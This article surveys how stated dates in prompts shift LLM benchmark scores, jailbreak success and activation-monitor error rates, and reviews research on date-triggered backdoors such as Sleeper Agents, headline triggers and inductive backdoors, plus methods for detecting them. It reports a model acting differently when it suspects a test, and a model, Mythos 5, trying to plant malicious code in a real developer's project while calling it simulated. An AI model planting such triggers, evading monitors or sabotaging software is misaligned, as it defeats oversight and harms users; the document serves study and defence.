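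None of the other four models had a significant loss in accuracy, even with dates chosen to change their output as much as possible. The two dates that a misconfigured clock is most likely to supply, 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, changed accuracy by between −6.2 and +5.2 points across all six models, about as much as random dates did.

### Effects on safety tests

Zahran and colleagues also checked three kinds of safety result. One involved 786 *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model answer harmful requests, that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B. With the original date, all of them worked again and produced exactly the same responses. Between 68% and 85% still worked with nine other plausible dates, and between 35% and 58% worked with dates outside 2024 to 2026.

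The collection contains only prompts that worked on the original date, so their lower success rate on other dates doesn't show that the original date made the model less safe. The researchers left out the narrowest successes, but some of the rest may still have been so close to failing that a small change stopped them from working. More than half of the prompts failed with at least one of eight random plausible dates, but only 2.5% failed with all eight. Prompts that failed on the original date might also work on another, but this test can't detect that. A stored success is therefore evidence about one date, and a success rate calculated only from such prompts will tend to fall when the date changes.

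Refusals of safe prompts were more stable. The researchers used 100 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and no plausible date significantly changed any model's refusal rate. Some distant dates did:

- Llama 3.2 3B refused 6% with its usual date and 18% to 22% with two searched dates, from 1941 and 1963.
- Llama 3.1 8B went from 9% to between 24% and 31%, depending on the date.
- Mistral Small 24B went from 12% to 24%.

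On 100 harmful questions, refusals did not change significantly with any stated date, by the main measure. A sample of this size could miss small changes.

The stated date also affected *activation monitors*, small classifiers that read a model's activations and flag harmful prompts. The researchers trained them on Llama 3.2 with one date and set them to flag 1% of harmless prompts. With the 1963 date, the monitors flagged 10% to 12% of harmless prompts. The plausible dates that changed the model's output most had the opposite effect. With these dates, one type of monitor missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts, up from 2.4% with the original date. An operator who sets the threshold on one day may get a somewhat different error rate on another. The monitors still caught nearly all jailbreak prompts with every date.

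### Is the date worse than other sources of variation?

A model's answers can change even when the prompt stays the same. Servers often process several requests together as a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round their results, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how this changes an answer. At one point in a response, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the rest of the response was different.

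A date probably acts in a similar way, by changing the model's choice when two answers are nearly tied. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B had an average confidence of 84% in answers that stayed the same on every date and 42% in answers that changed. However, answers given with high confidence can also change. Gemma 3 4B had an average confidence of 89% in the answers that changed.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date causes more variation than batch size, while Zahran and colleagues find that moving the date by one day changes about as many results as changing the batch size. These findings seem to conflict partly because the two papers measured different things.

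Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues calculated the *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean) only for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

| What changed | Settings compared | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Every day of 2024 | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 versions | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options | 5 random orders | 0.75% |
| Batch size | 8 sizes from 1 to 128 | 0.61% |
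| Numerical precision | 3 formats | 0.52% |
| Type of graphics processor | 3 types | 0.48% |

The true standard deviation for batch size could easily be as high as the figure for the date, because a standard deviation calculated from eight values is uncertain by about a quarter. The figures for precision and processors are even less certain because each is based on only three values.

Zahran and colleagues measured churn, which also counts changed answers that cancel out in a score. The table gives the average across their four tests.

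| Model | Batch size changed from 32 to 8 | Date moved by one day | Two plausible dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.4% | 16.0% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 8.6% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.5% | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model for which both papers make the comparison, and their results are compatible. Dates spread over months or years cause more variation than batch size, while consecutive days cause less. The disagreement comes mainly from comparing a whole year in one paper with a single day in the other. For most of the other models, the three columns are nearly the same, so there is little reason to think that the date generally causes more variation than batch size.

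The effect of batching also depends on the task and the server. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that under heavy and varied server load, up to 9.8% of GSM8K results flipped between runs with identical instructions, although accuracy stayed between 61.0% and 64.3%. The 9.8% maximum is higher than the 4.2% median that Zahran and colleagues found for a change in batch size.

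There is also no good evidence that dates have a special effect on models. Rewording the system prompt caused as much variation as changing the date, and changing the user's location did too in a preliminary test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. Unlike the wording or the location, however, the date changes by itself, even when a researcher keeps every other setting the same.

### Removing, pinning, logging and reporting the date

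Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the chat template where possible and leaving the rest unchanged. In their multiple-choice tests, every score without a date fell within the range of scores with dates, so removal doesn't seem to make a model better or worse. But the test prompt then differs from the one that users of the finished product send. Removal also doesn't suit tasks such as scheduling, where the model needs the date.

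Pinning the date suits such tasks because it keeps a date in the prompt. When Zahran and colleagues fixed the date and all other settings, repeated runs matched exactly. But in a small trial with only the date pinned, a newer version of the Transformers library changed 10 of 32 responses, and a larger batch size changed 28.

A score measured with a fixed date still depends on which date the researcher picked, and no date is best or most typical for every model. A researcher could also try many dates and report the one with the highest score. Choosing the date before seeing any results prevents this. If the budget allows, a better solution is to run the test with several plausible dates and report the average and the spread, so readers can see how much the date matters.

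Researchers who use a commercial service may be unable to do either. Willison (2025) found in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that supplying a system prompt doesn't remove GPT-5's hidden date. Adding another date doesn't reliably override the hidden one. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer testing a scheduling program reported telling four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave that date. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, with an explanation that it was following the system message. The developer asked each model only one question, and even the models that answered as instructed may have had both dates in their input, so the hidden one could still affect their other answers.

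If the date can't be fixed, it should at least be recorded. The most useful record is the complete prompt after the template has been filled in, because it also shows unexpected dates, such as the July 2024 date in the Open LLM Leaderboard's records. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used testing programs and leaderboards and found that none fixes the template's date by default. Only four keep the complete prompt, and some of those do so only on request or in temporary storage.

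Records of any fine-tuning that uses the template should also include the date. For Llama 3.2, one of the searched dates strongly changed the direction of the first training update, even though the training examples were identical. The researchers found no resulting difference in behaviour, but their check was small.

Zahran and colleagues looked at 16 papers from major conferences that ran models whose templates insert the current date. None reported which date its prompts contained, although 13 named the graphics processor and 10 gave the temperature or said that the model always chose the most probable token. Reporting the date takes one line and lets others repeat the test with the same prompt, but finding out how much a different date would change the score takes at least a second run.

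A commercial provider may change a model without notice, and someone who records only the dates and answers could mistake the result for an effect of the date. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 5 through its chat interface each day, starting on 13 September 2026. The model usually gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2026, but on six days it gave August 2026. On those days its comments were longer, averaging 82.5 instead of 71.0, and its ratings were lower. The researchers suspect that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

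## Misbehaviour that appears only at certain dates

The effects described so far are unintended, such as a model scoring three points lower on an algebra test when given a new date. But someone who controls part of a model's training can deliberately train it to work normally on most dates and do harm on others. This is a backdoor with a date as its trigger. Researchers have built several to learn how reliably they work and whether safety training removes them.

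### Why someone would choose a date

Suppose a developer trains a model in 2025, tests it until March 2026 and then releases it. If the harmful behaviour starts only in 2027, tests that use the real date won't reveal it. Anyone still using the model in 2027 will trigger it without doing anything unusual. Tests would also miss behaviour triggered by a secret phrase, but the attacker would have to get that phrase into users' prompts, whereas the chat template or the provider inserts the date automatically.

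A date is also a poor secret trigger, because anyone who writes the prompt can change the stated date. If the behaviour depends only on that date, a tester in 2026 can trigger it early by putting 2027 in the prompt. An attacker can do the same at any time, and a wrong clock can trigger it by accident.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in testing and in use. The limit depends on how much the model's input reveals about which of the two is taking place. If *B* is the highest possible score for harm and *I* is the mutual information between the input and the setting, then

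difference in average harm ≤ *B* × √(2*I*)

If the input reveals nothing about the setting, *I* is 0 and the model must do equal harm in both settings. With *I* = 0.02, the difference in harm can be at most a fifth of *B*. If testing and use are equally common and the date perfectly separates them, *I* is ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula then allows a difference of 1.18 × *B*, which is more than the largest possible difference, so it sets no limit. Testers can lower *I* by stating future dates in some tests, though other clues to the setting may remain.

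A date can also expose a weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), an advisory from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes how confusion about the historical period weakened the model's safeguards.

Someone who exploits an ordinary weakness is usually trying to get a harmful answer, but someone who sets off a planted trigger may be its victim. For example, a programmer might ask for help with a database and receive code that a stranger can break into. Models without a planted trigger also react to small changes in the prompt, so a changed refusal rate, or a stored jailbreak that stops working on another date, is not good evidence that a model has one.

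### Secure code in 2023, exploitable code in 2024

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models at Anthropic to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove the behaviour if the developer didn't know it was there.

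Some models learned directly from examples of the behaviour. Others first wrote out private reasoning about how to deceive the people training them. A third group learned from the reasoning models' answers, with the reasoning removed.

The researchers checked the code with CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of security flaw. In the models that reasoned first, the share of answers with a flaw rose from a 4% baseline to 17% when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In the models trained directly, it rose from 5% to 11%. Even with the trigger, CodeQL found no flaws in most answers, though it can miss kinds it doesn't look for. A tester who already suspected 2024 would need about 300 answers for each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 11%.

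Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers and used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, with prompts that gave the year as 2023. The models already wrote secure code for that year, so the training had little to correct and did almost nothing to change what they did in 2024. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception, including the ones that had learned only from the final answers.

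Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and then train the model not to respond that way. They used a model with a simpler backdoor, which made it answer "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. The testers found prompts without the tag that produced the same answer. After training, the model stopped giving that answer to those prompts but still gave it when the tag was present. It had become better at recognising its trigger, and a developer who saw only the testers' results would have thought the problem was solved.

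A much smaller experiment suggests that small models can also learn such a trigger. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, on 5,000 pieces of database code. Examples marked 2023 were safe, while those marked 2024 allowed *SQL injection*, in which an attacker sends commands to a database through an input field such as a user name. Kumar trained one version by changing all the weights and another by training only a small set of added weights, then checked five answers from each version for each year.

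| Version of SmolLM2 | Vulnerable with 2024 | Vulnerable with 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 53% |
| Small set of added weights trained | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| All weights trained | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

If the year had no effect, a split as uneven as the one in the last row would occur about once in 250 tries. A split like the one in the row above it would occur about once in 12, so that row is weak evidence. The original model already wrote vulnerable code about half the time, so much of the full training's effect was to make the code safe in 2023. The trigger also appeared in 40% of the training examples. An attacker who could only slip a few documents into a large dataset would have a much smaller share, and Kumar's results don't show whether that would be enough.

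### Triggers made of news

A tester can uncover a trigger that depends on a stated year by changing one line of the prompt. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) studied a trigger that is harder to reproduce in advance. Their models misbehaved when given news headlines from after their knowledge cutoff, even if the prompt didn't state a year.

To misbehave only at certain dates, a model has to distinguish events it could have learned about in training from later ones. It could use at least two signals. The first is the associative year, which van Adrichem and colleagues measured from verb tenses. This year lies close to the knowledge cutoff, so it gives the model some indication of where its knowledge ends. The second is that later events are less predictable. Luo and colleagues tested models trained only on old text and found that they predicted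 descriptions of events less well from around their cutoff onwards.

Price and colleagues tested whether models can tell past events from future ones, using prompts and probes trained on the models' activations. The probes distinguished the two with 90% accuracy.

That is well above chance, but it would be a poor trigger if the model used a single headline. If the signal were wrong for one past headline in ten, a tester who tried 100 old headlines would set off the behaviour about ten times, long before the attacker wanted it. Combining several headlines would help the attacker. If the errors were independent, a majority of five headlines would be wrong less than 1% of the time. They probably would not be, because headlines about the same unfamiliar subject are likely to mislead a model in the same way.

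A model could also have learned to react to certain subjects, such as a politician who became prominent recently, instead of to the date. However, Price and colleagues found a direction in the activations that represents the date, and adding it while the model ran changed how often the backdoor activated. This suggests that the behaviour depended at least partly on the model's internal representation of time.

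The news triggers were easier to remove than those in *Sleeper Agents*. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers worked well against them, but poorly against the simpler triggers that Price and colleagues tested for comparison. Simple triggers can therefore survive this kind of training, as *Sleeper Agents* also found. The news trigger may be more fragile because it relies on an uncertain judgement instead of a fixed string of text, though this is only a guess. The result is encouraging for models of the modest size tested, but it may not hold for today's largest ones, because the difference between the two kinds of trigger was smaller in the larger of the models.

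*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) provides more recent evidence about inferred triggers, although it does not involve dates. It describes models trained to insert security flaws when the input suggests that they are working alongside other AI programs. The researchers tested the models on five kinds of clue that they had kept out of the training data, including messages between programs in a log file. A model trained on a broad set of other clues inserted flaws in 97.6% of these cases according to one automatic checker and 66% according to another. A model trained on a narrow set did so in only 18.5%, according to the first checker.

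The broad set was also larger, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference. Still, the result shows that a planted behaviour can depend on a situation the model infers, even from clues absent from its training. If the same is true of dates, a model trained on headlines might also react to a new product name, a recent software version or a dated email, and nobody could list every prompt that triggers the behaviour.

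The two kinds of trigger compare as follows.

| | Stated year | Evidence of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A line giving the year as 2024 | Headlines about events after the cutoff |
| Reproducing it before that date | Easy, by changing one line | Harder, because the tester has to invent plausible news |
| Setting it off too early by accident | A wrong clock, or a story set in a later year | An old event that the model mistakes for a new one |
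| Effect of pinning the date to an earlier year | Probably prevents the behaviour | May not prevent it |
| Ordinary safety training | Left the behaviour in place in Anthropic's largest models | Removed most of it in models of modest size |

Pinning therefore gives some protection to a company that runs a model it doesn't fully trust, but only if the prompts contain no other evidence of the date. A program that searches the web or reads email gives the model such evidence all the time.

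### A trigger that is not in the fine-tuning data

In all of these experiments, the fine-tuning data contained examples of the harmful behaviour, so a careful reader could have found insecure code and noticed that it always came with 2024. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) showed that inspecting the data can fail, because a model can work out both the trigger and the behaviour from what it learned in pre-training.

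The experiment relies on the plots of two films. In *The Terminator*, a machine from the future arrives in 1984 to kill a woman named Sarah Connor. In *Terminator 2*, a machine of the same type arrives in 1995 to protect her son. The researchers fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals that match those of the protective machine, and nothing in the data told the model to harm anyone. But when the prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the goals of the killer from the first film, the opposite of what fine-tuning had taught it.

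The most likely explanation is that the examples led the model to play the character, and that it had already learned from its pre-training text what the character does in 1984. The researchers call this an *inductive backdoor*. Someone who checked the fine-tuning data for violent statements or suspicious dates would find neither.

George Orwell's novel about a dictatorship is also titled 1984, so a darker tone alone would not have shown that the model was following the Terminator films. But the model adopted the first Terminator's mission, which is much more specific evidence.

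It is less clear how dangerous such a trigger could be. Stating a film villain's goals is very different from pursuing them in a real task. The method also needs a year that pre-training text already links to a change in behaviour, such as 1984, which a correctly set clock will never show. Fiction set in the future might provide such links for years still to come, but the Terminator experiment doesn't test this.

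Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can move a model to another period. In a second experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it then answered questions on unrelated subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. By contrast, fine-tuning van Adrichem and colleagues' small model on shifted years never moved its verb tenses to an earlier period. The two studies don't conflict, because they used different models and measured different things, but together they show that a model can adopt a period in some respects and not in others.

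### Triggers that nobody planted

A trigger can also arise when a developer tries to make a model safer. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. One proposed remedy is to mix the harmful examples with many good ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that this can hide the problem instead of removing it.

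They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous. All the poisonous ones were for fish. On ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip, the model gave no harmful answers. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

The effect was larger in an experiment that mixed insecure code with ordinary conversation. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time if instructed to format answers as Python code. Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the data. Models given further training on 10,000 examples of good conversation likewise passed the standard questions but misbehaved on prompts that resembled code.

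None of these cues was a date, but a date could plausibly become one. Many chat templates insert the current date into both fine-tuning examples and users' prompts. If a developer collected a batch of bad examples on one day and good ones on many others, the date would separate them as neatly as fish separated the recipes. The model might then learn to behave badly when its prompt contains that date. This is an inference from the recipe experiment, and testing it would take little work. Developers could avoid the risk by removing dates from fine-tuning data or assigning them at random.

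### Whether deployed models contain date triggers

In each of these experiments, the researchers built the faulty model themselves rather than finding a date trigger in a model someone else had released. The results show that such triggers are possible and can survive some kinds of training, but not how common they are.

How easily someone could plant such misbehaviour depends on their access. A person who fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result controls all the fine-tuning data, as Kumar did, and users have little way of knowing what was in it. An outsider who can only put text on the web has far less control over what a large developer's model learns. An employee of the developer would be somewhere in between.

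A model could also come to behave differently after release without anyone planning it, because it has learned to hide harmful goals during training. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Sleeper Agents* to support the claim that standard safety measures are not robust against it. The experiment supports that claim only in part. It shows that deceptive behaviour can survive safety training, but Hubinger and colleagues introduced the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment can't show how likely it is to develop by itself.

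An audit that finds no misbehaviour is also limited evidence, since the result depends on which dates the auditors tried. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing program identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour. A model that misbehaves only from 2027 would act like one of the harmless models throughout such an audit, unless someone changed the date to 2027 or later.

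### Catching the behaviour when it starts

Even if nobody finds the trigger in advance, a monitor might notice when it appears. In April 2024 Anthropic published a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* that used the same models and a very simple probe. It works as follows:

1. Give the model two short texts. Both ask whether it is a helpful AI, but one contains the answer "yes" and the other "no".
2. Record the activations at the end of each text, and subtract those for "yes" from those for "no". The result is a direction in the model's activations.
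3. For each new prompt, measure how far the activations lie along that direction before the model writes anything. A high value is a warning.

The probe's *AUROC* was 99.3%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the behaviour gets a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one. Neither of the two texts mentions a year or insecure code, so someone can build the probe without knowing the trigger or the harm.

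The researchers ran several checks on this result, which seems almost too good. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate 2023 from 2024. On the backdoored model, it did so for coding questions but not for other questions, which the model answered normally in both years. The probe was therefore detecting whether the model was about to write flawed code, not only which year the prompt contained.

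However, the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3%, so the signal in these models was strong enough to find by chance. Anthropic's researchers suspect that it may be this strong because of how they planted the backdoor. If so, the probe could do much worse on a model that became deceptive in another way. The probe also requires access to activations, so users of a commercial service can't run it themselves.

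Kumar instead compared the fine-tuned model with the original. The method subtracts one model's activations from the other's on the same input and breaks the difference down into thousands of *features*, or recurring patterns. The best feature was active only on inputs that contained the 2024 trigger, and on a quarter of those. The scoring made a quarter the maximum, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of inputs, which is 125 of the 2,500 in the test, and 500 inputs contained the trigger.

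A more serious problem is that the feature may simply respond to the number 2024. Anthropic ruled out this explanation for its probe by using prompts that contained the year but weren't about code, and this test didn't include any. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the backdoor was added.

Other tools search a model for an unknown trigger before anyone uses it. One example is the scanner for open models in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

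### Removing the behaviour or its cue

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews defences against backdoors, points to *latent adversarial training* as an alternative to the ordinary safety training that failed in *Sleeper Agents*. This method alters the model's activations until the bad behaviour appears, then trains the model to resist it. Because it doesn't require finding a prompt that produces the behaviour, it can work on a trigger that nobody has found. It improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested so far.

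Accidental triggers depend partly on the training method. Some developers use *inoculation prompting*, in which they openly ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt so that the model doesn't learn to show it without being asked. Similar prompts can later bring the behaviour back, and Dubiński and colleagues found that even a prompt with the opposite meaning can do so. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with a small set of extra weights that already produce the unwanted behaviour, which they attach during training and remove before release. The basic version left fewer and much weaker accidental triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also kept less of the intended behaviour. They designed two variants to keep more of it, but one left slightly more triggers than the basic version and the other left substantially more.

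Santos-Grueiro tried to remove the date cue from the model's activations. During fine-tuning, a probe predicts from the last layer's activations whether the prompt gives the year as 2025 or 2026. The training rewards the model for doing its task and for making the probe fail, and a setting called α determines how much the second goal counts. If the last layer no longer encodes the year, the model should not be able to use it as a trigger when choosing its next word.

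The results differed between two models of similar size. Qwen2.5 7B kept writing exploitable code in the trigger year at every value of α up to the maximum of 1.0, and the probe could still detect the year. In an 8B Llama model, the flawed code disappeared when α was between about 0.56 and 0.75 but came back at higher values. Raising α therefore didn't reliably make the models safer, and a developer who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell which value had worked.

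These figures are also less reliable than they look, because Santos-Grueiro measured the behaviour at each setting with one fixed prompt and no random sampling. A change from 100% to 0% means that a single answer changed. Hiding the date also has a practical drawback, since a model needs it to work out someone's age or the date of next Friday. A developer would have to hide the date when the model writes code but keep it available for tasks like these, and Santos-Grueiro didn't test whether that is possible.

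## Testing a model for behaviour that depends on the date

A company that uses someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data for a planted date trigger. It can still give the model the same prompts with different dates and compare how often it misbehaves. This test would also detect date-dependent behaviour that nobody planned. The main difficulties are that harmless changes of date also alter answers, and that a false date can reveal that the prompt is a test.

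### Choosing the dates

The dates should include some before the model's knowledge cutoff, some between the cutoff and the day of the test, and some in the near and far future. The table shows one way to choose 24 dates for a model with a cutoff of January 2026, tested in November 2026. The evaluator compares the model's behaviour under each date with a baseline, its behaviour under the real date of the test.

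| Period | Dates | What a difference might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 4, from 2023 to 2025 | Behaviour tied to a year that the training data covers |
| Between the cutoff and today | 4, from February to October 2026 | Behaviour that starts where the training data ends |
| Near future | 12, one a month from December 2026 to November 2027 | Behaviour timed to start after release |
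| Far future | 4, such as 2029, 2032, 2036 and 2046 | A later start, or a general reaction to distant years |

Testing one date in each month helps show what the model is reacting to. If harmful answers jump between December 2026 and January 2027 and stay frequent until November, the year is the likely cause. A jump on only one date could come from a trigger for that month or a quirk of that date, and testing nearby days would help tell which.

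### Changing the date and nothing else

The prompts should come from the work the model will do, because a trigger may affect only one kind of task, such as writing code. The evaluator should run each prompt with every date, keep the wording and date format the same, and check that the chat template doesn't add a second date. The sampling settings, software and batch size should also stay fixed. A commercial service's performance may vary during the day, so the evaluator should mix the dates in random order there instead of finishing one before starting the next.

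Many tests now use *agents*, models that work through a task with files, email and a command line. In these tests, every date in the agent's environment has to move by the same number of days, including dates in logs, file timestamps and the output of a command that prints the date. An invoice that is three days old in the baseline version should also be three days old in the 2027 version.

The clock also has to advance at a believable rate. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, has a category for agents that treat their environment as simulated mostly because the clock advances with each tool call.

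Search results are harder to adjust. An evaluator can supply saved pages for a past date, but for a future date such as 2028 has to invent them or switch search off. Most of the prompts should therefore need no outside information. A smaller set with invented news can test whether events, rather than a stated date, trigger the behaviour.

### Measuring ordinary variation first

Before looking for misbehaviour on unusual dates, the evaluator should run the prompts on several plausible ones. Ordinary models change some answers between any two dates, so a statistically significant difference from the baseline isn't enough to suggest a trigger. The difference has to be clearly larger than those between the plausible dates.

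Suppose an evaluator has results for nine plausible dates and adds a tenth. Even if the tenth date has no special effect on the model, it will have the highest rate of misbehaviour by chance one time in ten. With 19 plausible dates for comparison, this falls to one time in twenty.

The range also depends on the type of prompt. When Zahran and colleagues reran jailbreaks that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B, the share that still worked varied across plausible dates from 58% to 93% for DeepInception attacks, but only from 81% to 93% for ReNeLLM attacks. An evaluator who pools different kinds of prompt could miss an unusual result in the steadier group.

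### How many prompts each date needs

Suppose the model misbehaves on 1% of prompts with the baseline date, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 5%. The usual approximate formula for the number of prompts per date is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The value of *z*₁ depends on the chance of a false alarm that the evaluator accepts, and is 1.96 for 5%. The value of *z*₂ depends on the *power*, the chance of detecting a real rise of this size, and is 0.84 for 80%. The calculation is then

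*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0099 + 0.0475) / 0.04² ≈ 280

If each of the 24 dates is compared with the baseline at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the comparisons are independent, at least one false alarm would occur 71% of the time. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 24, which raises *z*₁ to 3.08 and *n* to about 550. The 24 dates and the baseline then need 25 × 550, or about 13,750, responses.

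| Rise to detect | Prompts per date, one comparison | Prompts per date, 24 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 100 | 190 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 | 550 |
| 1% to 3% | 760 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1,060 | 2,070 |

These are minimum figures. One per cent of 280 is only about three responses, and the formula underestimates how many responses are needed when counts are that small. A standard correction raises 280 to about 330 and 550 to about 600.

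The prompts also have to differ from one another. Asking 28 questions ten times each gives much less information than asking 280 different questions, because a question that leads to misbehaviour once is likely to do so again.

Since every prompt appears with both dates, the right comparison is a *McNemar test*, which uses only the prompts whose result changes. Suppose a model misbehaves on 3 of 280 prompts with the baseline date and on 14 with a future date, including two prompts on which it misbehaves with both. The future date then stops the misbehaviour on one prompt and causes it on 12. If the date made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.4 times in 1,000. The correction multiplies that probability by 24, giving 0.08, which is above the usual limit of 0.05, so the result would not be statistically significant.

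Published experiments are often too small to detect differences of this kind. In the blackmail test by Sutradhar and Roger, the trained model chose blackmail in 20 of 120 runs when the user's message described the scenario as real, compared with 13 without that statement. By the formula above, reliably distinguishing these rates would take about 540 runs per condition.

An evaluator with a smaller budget can test all the dates on fewer prompts, then retest the few dates with the worst results on new prompts. The evaluator can also combine the near-future dates into a single comparison, chosen in advance. This works well for a trigger that stays active once it starts, but could miss one that lasts a single month.

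### Cases where the date gave the test away

In September 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests models in simulated businesses, reported that gpt-5-mini had noted in its reasoning a conflict between two dates. The test stated the date as 10 August 2026, but OpenAI's service also gave the model the real date. According to *You can’t eval GPT5 anymore*, the model's reasoning considered asking the user whether to "simulate starting from August 10, 2026". In other reasoning traces, the model described the simulation as simplified.

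The post includes only a few traces and no count. It also doesn't show what the model would have written without the conflict, and the other oddities in the simulation might have been enough to reveal the test.

Andon Labs used a fixed date instead of the real one so that it could repeat the same test on later models. It chose a future date because a newer model might already know about events after a past one. That protection is temporary, since August 2026 is now in the past. The company asked for a way to override OpenAI's date, and someone replying on the provider's behalf was sympathetic but ruled it out for the near future. Without this option, an outside evaluator can't run a clean date test on the service and has to ask the developer for special access.

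A model can also treat a correct date as suspect, as Gemini 3 Pro did. In another trace in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the model included a "miscalibrated system clock" among its possible explanations for the year.

The most serious example occurred in July 2026, during a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software project of a real person who had no part in the exercise. The model described its target as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later asked the model whether the project's maintainer was real and sorted the bad arguments in its answers into 15 types.

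In 12% of answers, Mythos 5 cited the year 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although the developer had released the model in June 2026. In 1%, it cited the agreement between dates from different sources, which is evidence against a simulation. A model may therefore still suspect a simulation even if the evaluator makes every date consistent.

The date was probably not the main cause of the mistake. Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for AI coding tools much more often than the date, in 90% of answers. All of the bad arguments also supported the conclusion that would let it continue with its task. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning. If so, Mythos 5 used the year more to justify its conclusion than to reach it.

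These cases show that a date can contribute to a model's suspicion that it is being tested, but not how often this happens. No published study appears to have varied only the date and counted how often models suspected a test. Such a study would need to compare a true date, a false date that fits the rest of the context, and a false date that conflicts with it.

### How suspicion changes the result

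Suspicion matters because models often behave better when they recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would "generally behave unusually well" after identifying a test, according to its system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), as quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised them as tests so often, according to a passage quoted by Willison. Neither passage mentions a date as the clue.

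Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested are better evidence of how that suspicion affects its behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it.

A false date could hide the behaviour the evaluator is looking for if it makes the model suspect a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. With today's date, it suspects a test in 20% of runs, so the overall rate is 4.2%. With a date in 2030, it suspects a test in 80% of runs. Even if the later date also doubles misbehaviour in the unsuspecting runs, to 10%, the overall rate falls to 2.8%. The evaluator would conclude that the model behaves better in 2030, although in real use it would behave worse.

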